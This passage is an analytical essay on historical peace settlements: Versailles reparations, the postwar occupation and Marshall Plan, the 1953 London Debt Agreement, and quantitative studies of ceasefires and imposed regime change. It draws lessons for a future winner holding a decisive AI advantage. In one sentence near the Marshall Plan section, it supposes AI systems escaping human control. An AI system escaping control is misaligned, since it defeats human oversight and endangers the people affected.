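Keynes resigned from the British delegation in 1919 and argued in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* that the sums under discussion were far beyond Germany's means. He expected that trying to collect them would impoverish central Europe and end in another war. In *The Burden of the London Settlement*, he predicted that the 1921 payment schedule would not last, and by the summer of 1922 it had collapsed. Thies reports that the A and B bonds, the part of the debt the Allies really expected to collect, came to only 25% more than Keynes's own estimate of what Germany could pay, or 50% more if one leaves out what Germany had already delivered in goods.

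The best argument on Keynes's side is that Germany would have struggled to earn the foreign currency it needed to pay. The Allies had no use for paper marks, so the German government had to tax its citizens and then turn the proceeds into dollars, pounds or gold, which a country earns by exporting more than it imports. Mee's *Allied Reparations Policy, 1918-1923* cites an estimate that the schedule required a trade surplus equal to 80% of Germany's exports at the time, although Germany had run a small deficit before the war. Germans would have had to consume much less, or foreigners would have had to buy much more from them. The Allies made the second option harder by taxing German goods, and Britain and the United States also kept out German dyes. In 1921 Germany raised much of the foreign money it needed by selling paper marks, which lowered their value.

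The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied to Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946). He pointed out that many of Keynes's forecasts about German output had been wrong, and that Hitler's government later found far larger sums for rearmament. The rearmament spending shows that a German government could raise the money when it wanted to, but it is weaker evidence that Germany could have sent the money abroad, because the Nazis spent most of it at home, in marks. One of the British experts on the Dawes committee likewise estimated that taxing Germans as heavily as the victors taxed their own citizens would yield more than 4 billion marks a year for reparations, but he did not think Germany could transfer that much.

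Marks thinks the difficulty of transfer has been exaggerated and that Germany could have paid a good deal more but chose not to. She cites German government records showing that leaders in 1922 and 1923 put off tax reform and stabilising the currency in the hope of getting reparations reduced. She also argues that reparations did not cause the hyperinflation, because prices were rising before the payments began and rose fastest while Germany was paying very little. In 1931 the economist Costantino Bresciani-Turroni, whom Thies quotes, took the middle position that reparations had added to the budget deficit behind the inflation but were never its main cause.

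Hantke and Spoerer (2010), in *The imposed gift of Versailles*, estimate how much Germany saved because the treaty limited its army. The Reparation Commission pointed out these savings around 1920, and Keynes replied that war pensions cost Germany more than it saved, but later historians overlooked the issue. Germany's military spending fell from 3.28% of national output in 1912 to 0.93% in 1928, while France and Britain cut their shares by less than a fifth. If Germany had made cuts like theirs, it would have spent 7.8 billion marks more on its forces between 1924 and 1929, or 10.3 billion more if it had alarmed its neighbours and returned to its 1912 share. Reparations over those years cost 8.9 billion. The treaty's limits on the army therefore saved Germany roughly as much as reparations cost it, although by 1928 reparations exceeded the savings on either assumption.

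This is a counterfactual guess, and it concerns the budget, not the supply of foreign currency. The savings did nothing for the treaty's popularity. Hantke and Spoerer found hardly any discussion of them in the press or parliament of the later 1920s, and Germans saw the limit on their army as another humiliation.

Germany could probably have paid more than it did, but not the full 3 billion a year unless the Allies had bought far more German goods. Neither side wanted to bear the cost of making the schedule work.

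### The indemnity of 1871

Germany had imposed a similar demand on France after the Franco-Prussian War, and France had paid it. Thies estimates that the French indemnity, 5 billion francs, was about a quarter of France's yearly output, and that the 132 billion marks were about twice Germany's. Based on the national product figures Mee uses for 1921 and 1922, the German sum was more than three times yearly output. The ranges below follow from these two estimates for Germany.

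| Sum | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|
| French indemnity of 1871 | About 25% |
| London Schedule, all bonds | 200% to 320% |
| London Schedule, A and B bonds only | 75% to 120% |
| What Germany paid, 1919 to 1932 | 30% to 50% |

Relative to its output, then, Germany paid at least as much as France had. But France paid in less than three years, while Germany took thirteen. Even in the late 1920s, Germany was paying only about 2.5% of its output each year. A burden the size of France's was clearly bearable, but the A and B bonds together were three to five times heavier, so the French example does not prove that Germany could have paid them.

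The terms differed in other ways that may have mattered as much. France owed a fixed sum, so it kept whatever else it earned. It could borrow the money by selling bonds, mostly to its own citizens. German troops withdrew from French territory as the instalments arrived, so each payment bought something the French badly wanted. Germany's payments in the early 1920s bought very little, though its later acceptance of the Young Plan in return for the evacuation of the Rhineland was closer to the French arrangement. Paying still did not reconcile France to the peace, because it never accepted the loss of Alsace-Lorraine, which it took back in 1919.

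### Why the settlement failed

Historians have blamed the failure on terms that were too harsh, terms that were too lenient to restrain Germany, poor enforcement, and Germans' refusal to accept the treaty as fair.

The Nazis gained votes as Germany's reparations payments fell, which suggests that harsh payments did not directly drive Germans to extremism. The party won less than 3% of the vote in May 1928, a year of nearly record payments. Its share rose to 18.3% in September 1930, after the Young Plan had lowered the payments, and to 37.3% in July 1932, a year after the payments had stopped.

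Hardship did help the Nazis, but much of it came from causes other than the treaty. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines voting in about a hundred cities and a thousand districts between 1930 and 1933, during and just after Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's spending cuts and tax rises. The Nazi vote rose more where the cuts were deeper. If a city's spending fell by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread), its Nazi vote was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Austerity was also linked to Nazi support among neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets.

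*Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar estimate for the collapse of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. The failure raised the Nazi vote by up to 2.9 percentage points in the towns exposed to it, and by about 6 points in those with a long history of antisemitism. Dresdner, another big bank, also failed and had similar economic effects, but Nazi votes did not surge in the same way, probably because the press and Nazi propaganda had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager.

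Reparations played some part in both events. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end reparations, and the dispute with France over them limited how much Germany's central bank could help Danatbank. But neither study can measure the effect of the treaty, because every German town was subject to it. The studies explain why some places turned to the Nazis more than others, but not how many Germans would have done so under a milder peace.

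The view that the peace was too lenient rests on the balance of power it left behind. Germany kept most of its industry, and the war had done its worst damage in France and Belgium. When Germany didn't pay reparations, the victors had to finance their own reconstruction, so Marks concludes that the war and the settlement left Germany stronger relative to its neighbours. But harsher terms, such as breaking Germany up or occupying it for decades, would have needed more soldiers and more agreement among the Allies. The Allies could not enforce even the actual treaty, so a harsher one would probably have failed sooner.

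The evidence for poor enforcement is stronger. Germany made its one large cash payment before 1924 while Allied troops held its customs posts, and stopped paying once they left. The United States never ratified the treaty, Britain opposed the occupation of the Ruhr, and each new plan gave up some means of compelling Germany to pay in exchange for its promise to pay a smaller amount. The evidence on disarmament is more mixed. Marks counts it among the clauses that France failed to enforce, but Hantke and Spoerer cite research showing that secret spending on rearmament in the 1920s never exceeded 10% of the official military budget. The limits may have held fairly well until a German government decided to ignore them openly.

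Enforcement was necessary because hardly any Germans thought the treaty fair. In 1929 the German government stated that it and all its predecessors had rejected the charge of war guilt. That year the Nationalist Party and the Nazis forced a referendum on a bill to renounce the charge. The Reichstag rejected the bill by 317 votes to 82, and the referendum then failed because only 13.8% of registered voters took part. But Marks and Thies both think the campaign turned Hitler into a national figure. Most Germans seem to have resented the treaty but put up with it while times were good, and the Nazis could still exploit that resentment when the Depression came.

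The last two explanations fit the evidence best, and they depend on each other. A treaty that the loser considers unjust needs constant enforcement, and the Allies were neither united nor determined enough to provide it. Marks reaches a similar conclusion about reparations. She thinks it was unwise to demand them without rigorous enforcement, because Germans took the demand as an insult. Removing the insult might also have worked. Austria and Hungary suggest that the wording of Article 231 was not enough to cause outrage by itself, but they are a poor test because they were much weaker than Germany and paid very little.

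### A winner that does not need the loser

The Allies depended on Germany to carry out the terms. Only German miners could dig the coal, only the German government could collect the taxes, and only German firms could earn the dollars to pay reparations. A winner with an automated economy and army would need none of this help, and could seize a mine if it wanted one. Such a winner could therefore learn little from the long struggle over how to make Germany pay, and the failure of Versailles is not evidence that such a winner's terms would also collapse.

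The Allies' quarrels are more relevant. In 1919 the Allies could have imposed almost any terms on Germany. Within five years they had lost most of that power, mainly because France wanted security, Britain wanted trade and American lenders wanted their money back. A coalition with a decisive AI advantage could split in the same way, for example if one member wanted to keep its rivals disarmed and another wanted to sell to them. Its members would do well to settle such disagreements before they impose any terms.

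The lesson people often draw from Versailles, that a harsh peace leads to another war, gives victors a reason for restraint only if the loser can recover. Germany's resentment mattered to France because Germany was likely to become the stronger of the two. A winner that expected its lead to last would not have this reason to be moderate, and might maintain an unjust settlement for as long as white Southerners maintained theirs after Reconstruction, or longer. Its reasons for restraint would have to be moral ones, or doubts about how long its lead would last.

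A single case also cannot show whether smaller reparations, a firmer France or the absence of the Depression would have saved the peace. But some of the Allies' choices gained them so little that a future winner could safely avoid those choices on this evidence alone. The Allies could have negotiated with the Germans in person and let an outside court judge the disputed claims. They could also have left out Article 231, probably without losing any money, because Germany had already agreed before the armistice to pay for damage to civilians.

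## Occupation, aid and debt relief in Western Europe, 1945 to 1953

The Allies treated Germany far more harshly in 1945 than in 1919, although people often describe the first peace as harsh and the second as generous. They fought until Germany surrendered unconditionally, then abolished its government and divided the country into American, British, French and Soviet zones. They also put the land east of the rivers Oder and Neisse under Polish and Soviet control. About 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from their homes there and elsewhere in eastern Europe, and hundreds of thousands of them died. More generous treatment began two or three years later, and only in the western zones.

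| | After 1918 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Germany kept its own | The Allies took full authority, and no German state existed again until 1949 |
| Territory | Germany lost about 13%, and its colonies | Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, and the Allies divided the rest |
| Occupation | The Rhineland, until 1930 | The whole country, until 1955 in the west |
| Armed forces | An army of up to 100,000 men | None until West Germany began to rearm in 1955 |
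| Leaders | The Kaiser escaped trial | A tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced twelve leaders to death |
| Money | Reparations of 132 billion gold marks, on paper | Removal of factories at first, then aid and debt relief in the west |

The two cases are a poor test of whether mild terms work better than harsh ones, because West Germany got harsh terms first and mild ones afterwards. Total defeat may also have helped the second settlement work. When the fighting stopped in 1918, German troops were still on foreign soil, and nationalists could tell voters that politicians had betrayed an unbeaten army. That claim was not credible in 1945, when Allied troops occupied all of Germany. The rivals of a coalition that only had better AI would be more like the Germans of 1918, because they would see little evidence that they had lost.

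### From dismantling to recovery

The American army's first orders were to do nothing for the German economy beyond preventing disease and unrest. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to hold German industry to about half its 1938 level. They planned to dismantle around 1,500 factories and take the machinery as reparations. The Soviet Union stripped its zone much more thoroughly.

This policy soon became expensive. In 1947 industry in the western zones produced only 34% of its 1938 output, so the zones could not pay for the food they imported. American and British taxpayers paid instead, while Allied engineers dismantled factories whose exports might have paid for the food. Germany's neighbours suffered too, because they had long relied on German coal and machinery and now had to buy from the United States, though they were short of dollars. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*,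 puts Europe's external deficit at about $9 billion a year in 1946 and 1947. The western Allies would have had good reasons to revive Germany even if the Soviet Union had been friendly.

The Soviet threat made the change faster and much larger. In 1947 the Americans and British merged their zones, and the American commander received new orders stating that Europe needed a stable and productive Germany. That June George Marshall, the American secretary of state, proposed a large aid programme for the whole continent. The United States had already given $13 billion since the summer of 1945, and Crafts thinks Congress would never have paid for another programme of that size without the Cold War. A communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 secured a large majority for Marshall's programme. Exporters and farmers also wanted the sales it would bring, and the unions gave their support once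 the law provided for American ships to carry the goods.

Marshall's offer was open to the Soviet Union and its satellites, which refused it. If they had accepted, Congress would presumably have voted the plan down. The Americans were therefore willing to pay for Europe's recovery largely because part of Europe opposed them.

Dismantling continued after the aid began. The Allies shortened the list of factories to be dismantled in 1947 and again in November 1949, but for more than a year they were removing some German machines while American money paid for others. France was the most reluctant to let German industry recover because Germany had invaded it three times in seventy years. It agreed in stages, and in 1951 it joined West Germany and four other countries in a treaty that put all their coal and steel under one authority. Germans could accept these rules more easily than controls on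 Germany alone because the rules also bound French steelmakers.

### Self-government in stages

The Allies gave power back to the Germans in stages, starting with local government. Towns in the American zone held elections in January 1946, and by the end of that year the zone's main states had constitutions and elected parliaments. In July 1948 the three western military governors invited the state premiers to call an assembly to write a constitution for western Germany. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, and protect individual rights.

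The premiers worried that a West German constitution would make the division of the country permanent, so they insisted on a provisional "Basic Law", drafted by 65 delegates from the state parliaments and not put to a referendum. The preamble described it as an order for a transitional period. Under Article 146, its last article, it would lapse on the day the German people freely adopted a constitution. Ten of the eleven state parliaments approved the Basic Law in May 1949. Bavaria's parliament voted against it but accepted that the state would be bound if the others agreed.

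The new West German state was not yet independent. Civilian high commissioners replaced the military governors, but the Allies kept control of foreign policy, disarmament and reparations. They could take back full authority if they thought security required it. They allowed West Germany its own foreign ministry in 1951 and ended the occupation in 1955, when the country joined NATO. The occupation lasted ten years, within the eight to twelve that Brian Orend allows for rebuilding a defeated state.

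Returning power in stages gave West German politicians a reason to cooperate, because each step brought them something their voters wanted. The French had a similar reason to pay their indemnity in the 1870s. The stages also limited the Allies' risk, since the Allies could see how the new government used each power before granting the next.

The Basic Law resembles an *interim arrangement*, a settlement that sets its own expiry date and the procedure for replacing it, except that the law named an occasion instead of a date. When the occasion came in 1990, the East German states joined the Federal Republic under the existing law, and politicians revised Article 146 instead of calling for a new constitution. Calling the law provisional had made it easier to accept in 1949, and by 1990 most people saw no need to replace it. But leaving the date open was safe partly because West Germans could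 vote their governments out in the meantime. Nobody could remove a winner with a decisive AI advantage that declared its own rule provisional and set no date.

The Basic Law at first did poorly on the tests of legitimacy set out earlier. The occupying powers had set its limits, and ordinary Germans never voted on it. It did much better later, because it protected rights and let voters remove those who governed them. Germans' later acceptance of it counts for something, since they had real opportunities to reject it. The drafters put a few principles beyond amendment, including human dignity and democracy. This is a kind of lock-in, but it mostly protects people's ability to change everything else.

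East Germans had suffered the same defeat as West Germans but got a different settlement. The Soviet Union took factories and goods from them until 1953 and backed a one-party state. When workers rose against that state in June 1953, Soviet troops used tanks to suppress the uprising. The regime lasted another 36 years, though it had to build a wall to keep its citizens in. As in the American South after Reconstruction, force kept an unjust order going for decades. The East German regime fell in 1989 because a later generation of Soviet leaders was unwilling to use force to save it. People living under an AI winner with automated police might also have to wait for leaders who are unwilling to use them.

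### How the Marshall Plan worked

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States sent Western Europe $12.5 billion. This was a little over 1% of American output each year and about 2% of the recipients' output, though this share varied widely between countries. Crafts gives these figures for some of them.

| Recipient | Aid, 1948 to 1951 ($ million) | Average yearly share of output |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,826 | 1.8% |
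| France | 2,445 | 2.2% |
| Italy | 1,316 | 2.3% |
| West Germany | 1,297 | 1.5% |
| Netherlands | 877 | 4.0% |
| Austria | 561 | 5.7% |

West Germany got less than half as much Marshall aid as Britain, and less relative to its output than most recipients. It also received American relief for occupied countries, which was worth more than its Marshall aid while the two programmes overlapped. Even its Marshall aid was mostly basic supplies. Food, animal feed and fertiliser made up 43% of it, and machinery and vehicles only 3%.

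Most of the aid arrived as goods. Suppose an Italian mill needed American cotton. The United States paid the American seller in dollars, and the mill paid the Italian government in lire. The government put the lire into a "counterpart fund", which Italy owned but could spend only on purposes that American officials approved. Italy got cotton it lacked the dollars to buy, and the state could then spend the mill's lire on roads or farm credit. France, Italy and West Germany spent more than 70% of their funds on production, such as power stations, mines and railways. Britain used 97% of its fund to pay off government debt.

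Marshall had said that the initiative should come from Europe, and in April 1948 the countries receiving aid founded the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation to coordinate their recovery. Aid roughly followed each country's dollar deficit. About $1.5 billion of it was conditional on these countries agreeing to settle their trade debts with one another as a group.

This last condition solved a problem that no country could fix alone. European currencies were not freely convertible, so Belgium could not spend the francs it earned in France on goods from the Netherlands. Each pair of countries had to balance its trade, so the smaller flow of goods limited the larger. The European Payments Union, which began in 1950, added up each member's surpluses and deficits with all the others and lent to members with temporary deficits. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* describes the Union as formally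 independent of the plan but backed by its money. By 1958 trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level, and West Germany was again selling machinery to its neighbours.

Each recipient also signed a treaty with the United States in which it promised sound finances and freer trade, and agreed to treat West German goods as favourably as any other country's. The Americans had trouble enforcing the financial promises. They wanted moderate governments in France and Italy so badly that they had to release the counterpart funds whatever those governments did. They made no serious attempt to talk the British government out of nationalising industries, because they needed Britain as an ally. They had also wanted a European customs union but got the more modest Payments Union. According to work cited in *It's not about the money* (Martinez, 2024), Italy even used its funds to support tight budgets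 when the Americans were urging it to invest.

### How much difference the aid made

In 1984 the economic historian Alan Milward argued that the Marshall Plan was too small to have saved Europe, as early accounts claimed, and that the recovery was well under way before it began. A short calculation supports his point about size. If the recipients had invested all the aid, investment would have risen by 2% of output. A country's capital (its factories, roads and machines) was worth about twice its yearly output, so capital would have grown one percentage point faster each year. Economists usually assume that each extra point of capital growth adds about 0.35 points to output growth, so the aid could have added at most about 0.35 points a year through investment. Much of the aid was in fact spent on food.

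In 1992, Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan estimated the Marshall Plan's effect by comparing countries. They found that a dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents, and that aid worth 2% of output raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Over the life of the plan, that would have left the recipients' output about 1% higher. Scarce imports mattered less than contemporaries believed. Western Europe got about 7% of its coal from the United States, and losing all of it would have reduced output by at most 3%.

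J. Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen argued in 1993 that the Marshall Plan mattered more for the policies it encouraged than for the money it provided. After the war, unions, employers and taxpayers in France and Italy were each waiting for someone else to bear the cost of balancing the budget, while prices kept rising. Aid worth 2% of output made the first concession less painful, so it may have ended the standoff sooner. It may also have helped workers and employers agree to a longer-term bargain, in which unions held back on wages and firms invested the profits. DeLong and Eichengreen called this effect vital but hard to quantify.

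That is a serious weakness, because nobody can observe how France would have settled its budget without the aid. Crafts points out that Sweden had developed its wage bargains without the plan, and that Italian wages stayed low mainly because so many people wanted work. Spain, which the plan excluded, opened its economy in 1959 and then grew almost one percentage point faster each year. Freer trade probably raised European incomes substantially, by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s on one estimate, but most countries could have freed their trade in another way a few years later.

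Later studies avoid part of the problem by comparing places or firms within one country. For *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (2023), Bianchi and Giorcelli collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the plan paid for in Italy. Provinces with more grants grew faster, but officials may have favoured promising provinces. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used differences in bombing between provinces after Italy's surrender in 1943. Allied aircraft were then supporting troops as the front moved north, so how heavily they bombed a province had little to do with its economic prospects. Provinces hit by one standard deviation more of this bombing (1,681 tons) later got 22% more grant money.

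The grants had large local effects. Where they were bigger, output of the major crops rose by a further 10% to 20%, the number of farm workers fell by 21%, and farmers used about four times as many tractors. More firms opened, and industry and services hired the people who had left farming. Better transport seems to explain much of this. Production of perishable fruit tripled, while production of nuts, which keep for months, did not clearly change. The gains also appeared only after the first new roads and railways had opened, about ten years after the first air raids.

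These results measure less than the effect of the whole plan. Some provinces may have gained by attracting firms and customers from others, which would not make Italy richer. It is also hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the destruction. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80% of their grants on new infrastructure. The least bombed fifth spent only 2%, because most of their old lines were worth repairing. Grants of the same size might have done less in a country whose railways were intact.

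Under a small part of the Marshall Plan, European managers toured American factories and learned their methods. The programme's founder later claimed that firms often raised productivity by 25% to 50% after a visit, but nobody at the time had compared them with firms that stayed at home. Michela Giorcelli later made that comparison for Italy, using firms that missed out because of an unexpected cut in the American budget. According to Martinez, she found that the programme raised productivity by about 20% within ten years. An earlier study of Britain found that such visits had no effect on an industry's productivity, perhaps because workers opposed the changes and weak competition let inefficient firms survive.

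Martinez compared three American loan programmes for Italian firms by matching borrowers with similar companies. Firms did best when they could choose what to buy and received it promptly. They gained nothing from a programme that allowed only American machines and could take a year to deliver them.

The Marshall Plan probably raised growth a little across Western Europe and a good deal in some places, and it may have led governments to adopt better economic policies several years earlier. Conditions were also unusually good, because the recipients had skilled workers, fairly competent governments and long experience of markets. Crafts notes that aid to poorer countries since then has not raised growth on average. A winner that sent the same share of its output to countries with weak governments should expect smaller benefits.

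### The London Debt Agreement

West Germany still had large foreign debts, much of them from interwar loans that Germany had stopped repaying under the Nazis. The western Allies had added to the debt after 1945 by giving some of their relief as loans. Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, explains why Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed to settle these debts, including those of the former state of Prussia. The Americans had warned him that West Germany would get no new private credit until it did, and the Allies had made a settlement a condition for ending the occupation.

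The negotiations lasted from 1951 to 1953, and the Germans took part in them, unlike in 1919. The Americans first offered to forgive everything they had lent since the war, but Britain could not afford to do the same. *The Economic Consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, McKee and colleagues, 2016) sets out the main terms.

- The creditors cut the debt from 29.7 billion to 14.5 billion marks. Estimates of the relief range from 10% to 22% of a year's output.
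- Yearly payments could not exceed 3% of what Germany earned from exports.
- The two sides would renegotiate if the payments became harder to bear than they had expected.

The 1921 schedule had required payments equal to about three-quarters of the value of German exports. With a limit of 3%, Germany could keep nearly all of what it earned by exporting more.

A debtor can abuse terms like these by making itself look poor. The negotiators knew that Germany had probably done so in the 1920s, and they guarded against it in one clause. West Germany argued that it should not have to pay the whole debt of a country when it was only part of that country, so the creditors postponed some of the interest until Germany reunited. Guinnane considers this sensible because West Germany had little control over reunification and could not delay it to avoid paying. Two days after reunification in October 1990,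 the German debt office announced new bonds to cover the postponed interest.

This relief cost private investors part of what Germany had promised them, and as the historian Stephen Schuker pointed out to Guinnane, their governments had imposed the loss for the sake of foreign policy. The agreement left out claims for damage done in the Second World War. West Germany made a separate agreement with Israel and Jewish organisations in 1952, but most of the eastern Europeans whom the Nazis had forced to work in German factories and farms waited until the 2000s for any compensation. Debt relief was good for peace and for Germany's neighbours, but it worked much less well as reparation, because many victims got nothing in 1953 even though bondholders recovered part of what they were owed.

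Germany paid off most of the reduced debt early, and within a decade it owed only about a sixth of the agreed sum. It is harder to establish whether the relief caused the growth that made this possible. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues tested this in two ways in the later published version of their study, *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (2019).

A study of West Germany's 1953 debt relief divided the country's public spending from 1948 to 1962 into fourteen categories. Spending per person on health, education, housing and economic development grew much faster after 1953 than spending on the other ten. The result was weaker when the effect was assumed to start in other years, as one would expect if 1953 was the turning point. But social spending might have pulled ahead without the relief. Adenauer faced an election in September 1953 and had promised more welfare,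 and the other ten categories included defence, though West Germany had no army until 1955. The relief also freed money for all fourteen categories, so the other ten are an imperfect comparison.

The second test compared West Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that resembled it before the agreement. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues built the control from fifteen countries, matching it to West Germany on exports, income, population and inflation. After the agreement, West German spending rose above the control's. The researchers estimate that spending might have been 17% lower without debt relief.

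That figure, 17% of the government's budget, seems too large to come from the saving on the debt alone. Even on the highest estimate, the creditors cancelled debt worth 22% of a year's output, which at 5% interest would have cost Germany about 1.1% of output a year. If the government spent a fifth of national output, 17% of its budget would be 3.4% of output, about three times as much. Most of the difference would have to come from indirect effects such as new credit and faster growth. This is possible, since Germany took on another 15 billion marks of foreign debt between 1953 and 1962, about as much as its creditors had written off. But a synthetic control estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set West Germany apart after 1953, such as the return of its independence or the recovery of its export industries. The economy had already been growing by 8% a year between 1950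 and 1952, according to a VoxEU summary of the research, so the agreement cannot have started the boom, though it probably helped to sustain it.

### Which parts a winner could copy

A winner with a decisive AI advantage could easily copy the procedures. It could ask the countries it helps to plan together, return powers on a published timetable, and set up institutions whose rules bind it as well as them. It could also limit any payment to a small share of what the payer earns, and tie postponed claims to events the payer can't influence. It could afford the aid too. The Marshall Plan cost the United States about 1% of its output a year, and a winner with an automated economy could probably spend far more.

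An actor with a decisive AI advantage would have less right to occupy other countries than the Allies had to occupy Germany, since countries that merely fell behind in AI have done nothing like what the Nazis did. The American treatment of Britain is a better precedent. Britain had not been an aggressor in the war. It received more aid than any other country, helped design the trade rules, and kept nationalising its industries while the United States paid for its imports.

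But Britain could bargain because the Americans needed its help against the Soviet Union. The Soviet threat also persuaded Congress to fund aid and France to let German industry recover. It probably made West Germans more willing to put up with the occupation, since the alternative they could see was East Germany. A winner that nobody can resist would have no such enemy. A common danger, such as AI systems that escape human control, might partly take its place, but it would give the winner a reason to supervise other countries' AI projects and little reason to make those countries rich or independent.

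The Allies also needed German coal and machinery for the rest of Europe, and by the 1950s they wanted German soldiers. This made their later promises to Germany believable, because breaking them would have weakened the Allies' own side. A winner with an automated economy and military would lack this reason to keep its word.

American aid to Western Europe changed with American interests. After the Korean War began, the United States turned much of its aid towards military production, and in 1952 it replaced the Marshall Plan with a programme that had both military and economic aims. The change did little harm because the recipients could by then largely support themselves, as the plan had intended. Countries whose workers and firms could not compete with a winner's machines might never be able to support themselves, and would still depend on the winner's payments when its interests changed.

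## Statistical studies of peace between states

Political scientists have looked beyond single cases such as Versailles by listing the wars or ceasefires of a long period and comparing how long peace lasted under different terms. Most of these studies examine whether the same states fought each other again. Others examine whether the former enemies had good relations, or whether the loser's own people rebelled. A settlement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

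### How the studies work

The peace between France and Germany that began in November 1918 lasted nearly 21 years. The one that began in 1945 has lasted 81 years so far, and nobody knows its final length. A researcher who averaged only the periods of peace that had ended would leave out the most successful ones.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem. It estimates the risk of failure in each year among the cases that have lasted until then. Suppose ten ceasefires begin, two fail in the first year, and two of the remaining eight fail in the second. The risk is 20% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the chance of lasting through both is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A ceasefire that is still holding when the records end counts for the years they cover and then drops out of the calculation.

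Researchers call this risk the hazard, and a common type of survival model relates it to the features of each case:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a baseline case after t years of peace. Each x is a feature, such as a demilitarised zone or the balance of power, and each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard. If b for a demilitarised zone were −0.69, a zone would multiply the hazard by exp(−0.69), or about 0.5. A yearly risk of 10% would fall to 5%, and the share of ceasefires that survived ten years would rise from 35% to 60%.

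The weakness of these studies is selection bias, because demilitarised zones and peacekeepers are not assigned at random. If governments agree to a zone only when they already want peace, zones will seem to work even if they do nothing. If the United Nations sends peacekeepers mainly to the worst conflicts, peacekeepers will seem useless even if they help. Researchers can reduce this bias by accounting for other factors, such as how often the two sides had fought before, or by comparing only closely similar cases. Neither method can correct for things nobody measured, such as how tired of war a government was.

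### Ceasefire terms and outside pressure

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003), the best-known study in favour of careful terms, examines a few dozen ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. Some failed quickly, such as one in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948 that broke down within three months. The next ceasefire in that war lasted for years. Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, and that useful terms included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outsiders and joint commissions to settle disputes. Such terms can make a surprise attack harder, or stop an accidental shooting at the border from turning into a war.

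Fortna later found that states usually put more into an agreement when peace will be hard to keep, which is roughly the opposite of the objection that they sign strong agreements when peace is likely anyway. If Fortna is right, selection bias makes strong agreements look less useful than they are. But *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. There are so few wars to study that the result evidently depends on which ones are included and what else is in the model. Strong terms are still worth having because they are a small burden compared with a war, but the evidence that they work is fragile.

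Suzanne Werner had offered another explanation in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), which used wars going back to 1816. She argued that former enemies fight again mainly because the balance of power between them has shifted. A state that has grown stronger since the ceasefire can expect to win better terms by fighting again. Germany's recovery after 1919 fits this well. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Werner and Amy Yuen applied similar reasoning to ceasefires that outsiders had pressed for, and found that these were more likely to fail. If outsiders stop a war early, at least one side may believe it would have won more by fighting on, and it has a reason to try again once the outsiders lose interest.

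A newer study, *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019), suggests that the kind of pressure matters. It covers every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Ceasefires reached under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves some party unhappy with the terms, but severe pressure also gives that party more to lose from another war, so it tries to renegotiate by talking. The results held when she compared only similar ceasefires with and without pressure. Even so, outsiders willing to use force may also be the most willing to stay and police the result, which could help explain the longer peace.

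A winner could apply much more pressure than any of these outsiders. It could probably stop wars between other countries and keep them from restarting, but that would not make either side think the terms were fair, and the fighting might resume if the winner withdrew its threat.

### Replacing the loser's government

A victor can also try to remove the loser's wish to fight again by changing who governs it. Lo and colleagues found strong evidence that peace lasted longer after wars that ended with the victor imposing a new regime, even when they controlled for factors such as later shifts in power and the two sides' history of conflict. The effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. Reiter added in E-International Relations that imposing a regime had kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

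The victory itself may cause part of this effect. Usually only a victor that has crushed its enemy can choose the enemy's next government, and a crushed enemy is unlikely to attack soon, whoever governs it. Reiter's main examples are Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945, but all three also hosted foreign troops and shared a new enemy with the victors. They are also not really three independent tests, because they came out of the same war.

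Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found by contrast that imposing a regime change damages relations between the intervening and target states more often than it improves them. They drew on a new dataset of imposed regime changes and a detailed study of the wars in the Congo. Downes explains in *Catastrophic Success* that the foreign patron and the imposed leader's own people usually want different things, so pleasing one alienates the other. A leader who obeys the patron risks a revolt, and one who turns against it risks being overthrown by the army that put him in power. Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* notes that imposed dictators are the most vulnerable, because they often have little support at home.

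In the Congo, for example, Rwanda and Uganda helped the rebel Laurent Kabila overthrow the longtime dictator Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997. Many Congolese saw Kabila as a Rwandan puppet, and Rwandan officers held senior posts in his army. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Within days Rwanda and Uganda were backing a new rebellion against him, and the war that followed drew in several other African states.

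The effects inside the country can be even worse. More than 40% of states that undergo an imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Sometimes the violence is part of destroying the old regime. After a Romanian invasion removed Hungary's Communist government in 1919, the government that replaced it carried out a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people. The Cato Institute's *Catastrophic Success* points out that regime change can also break up the army that had kept order.

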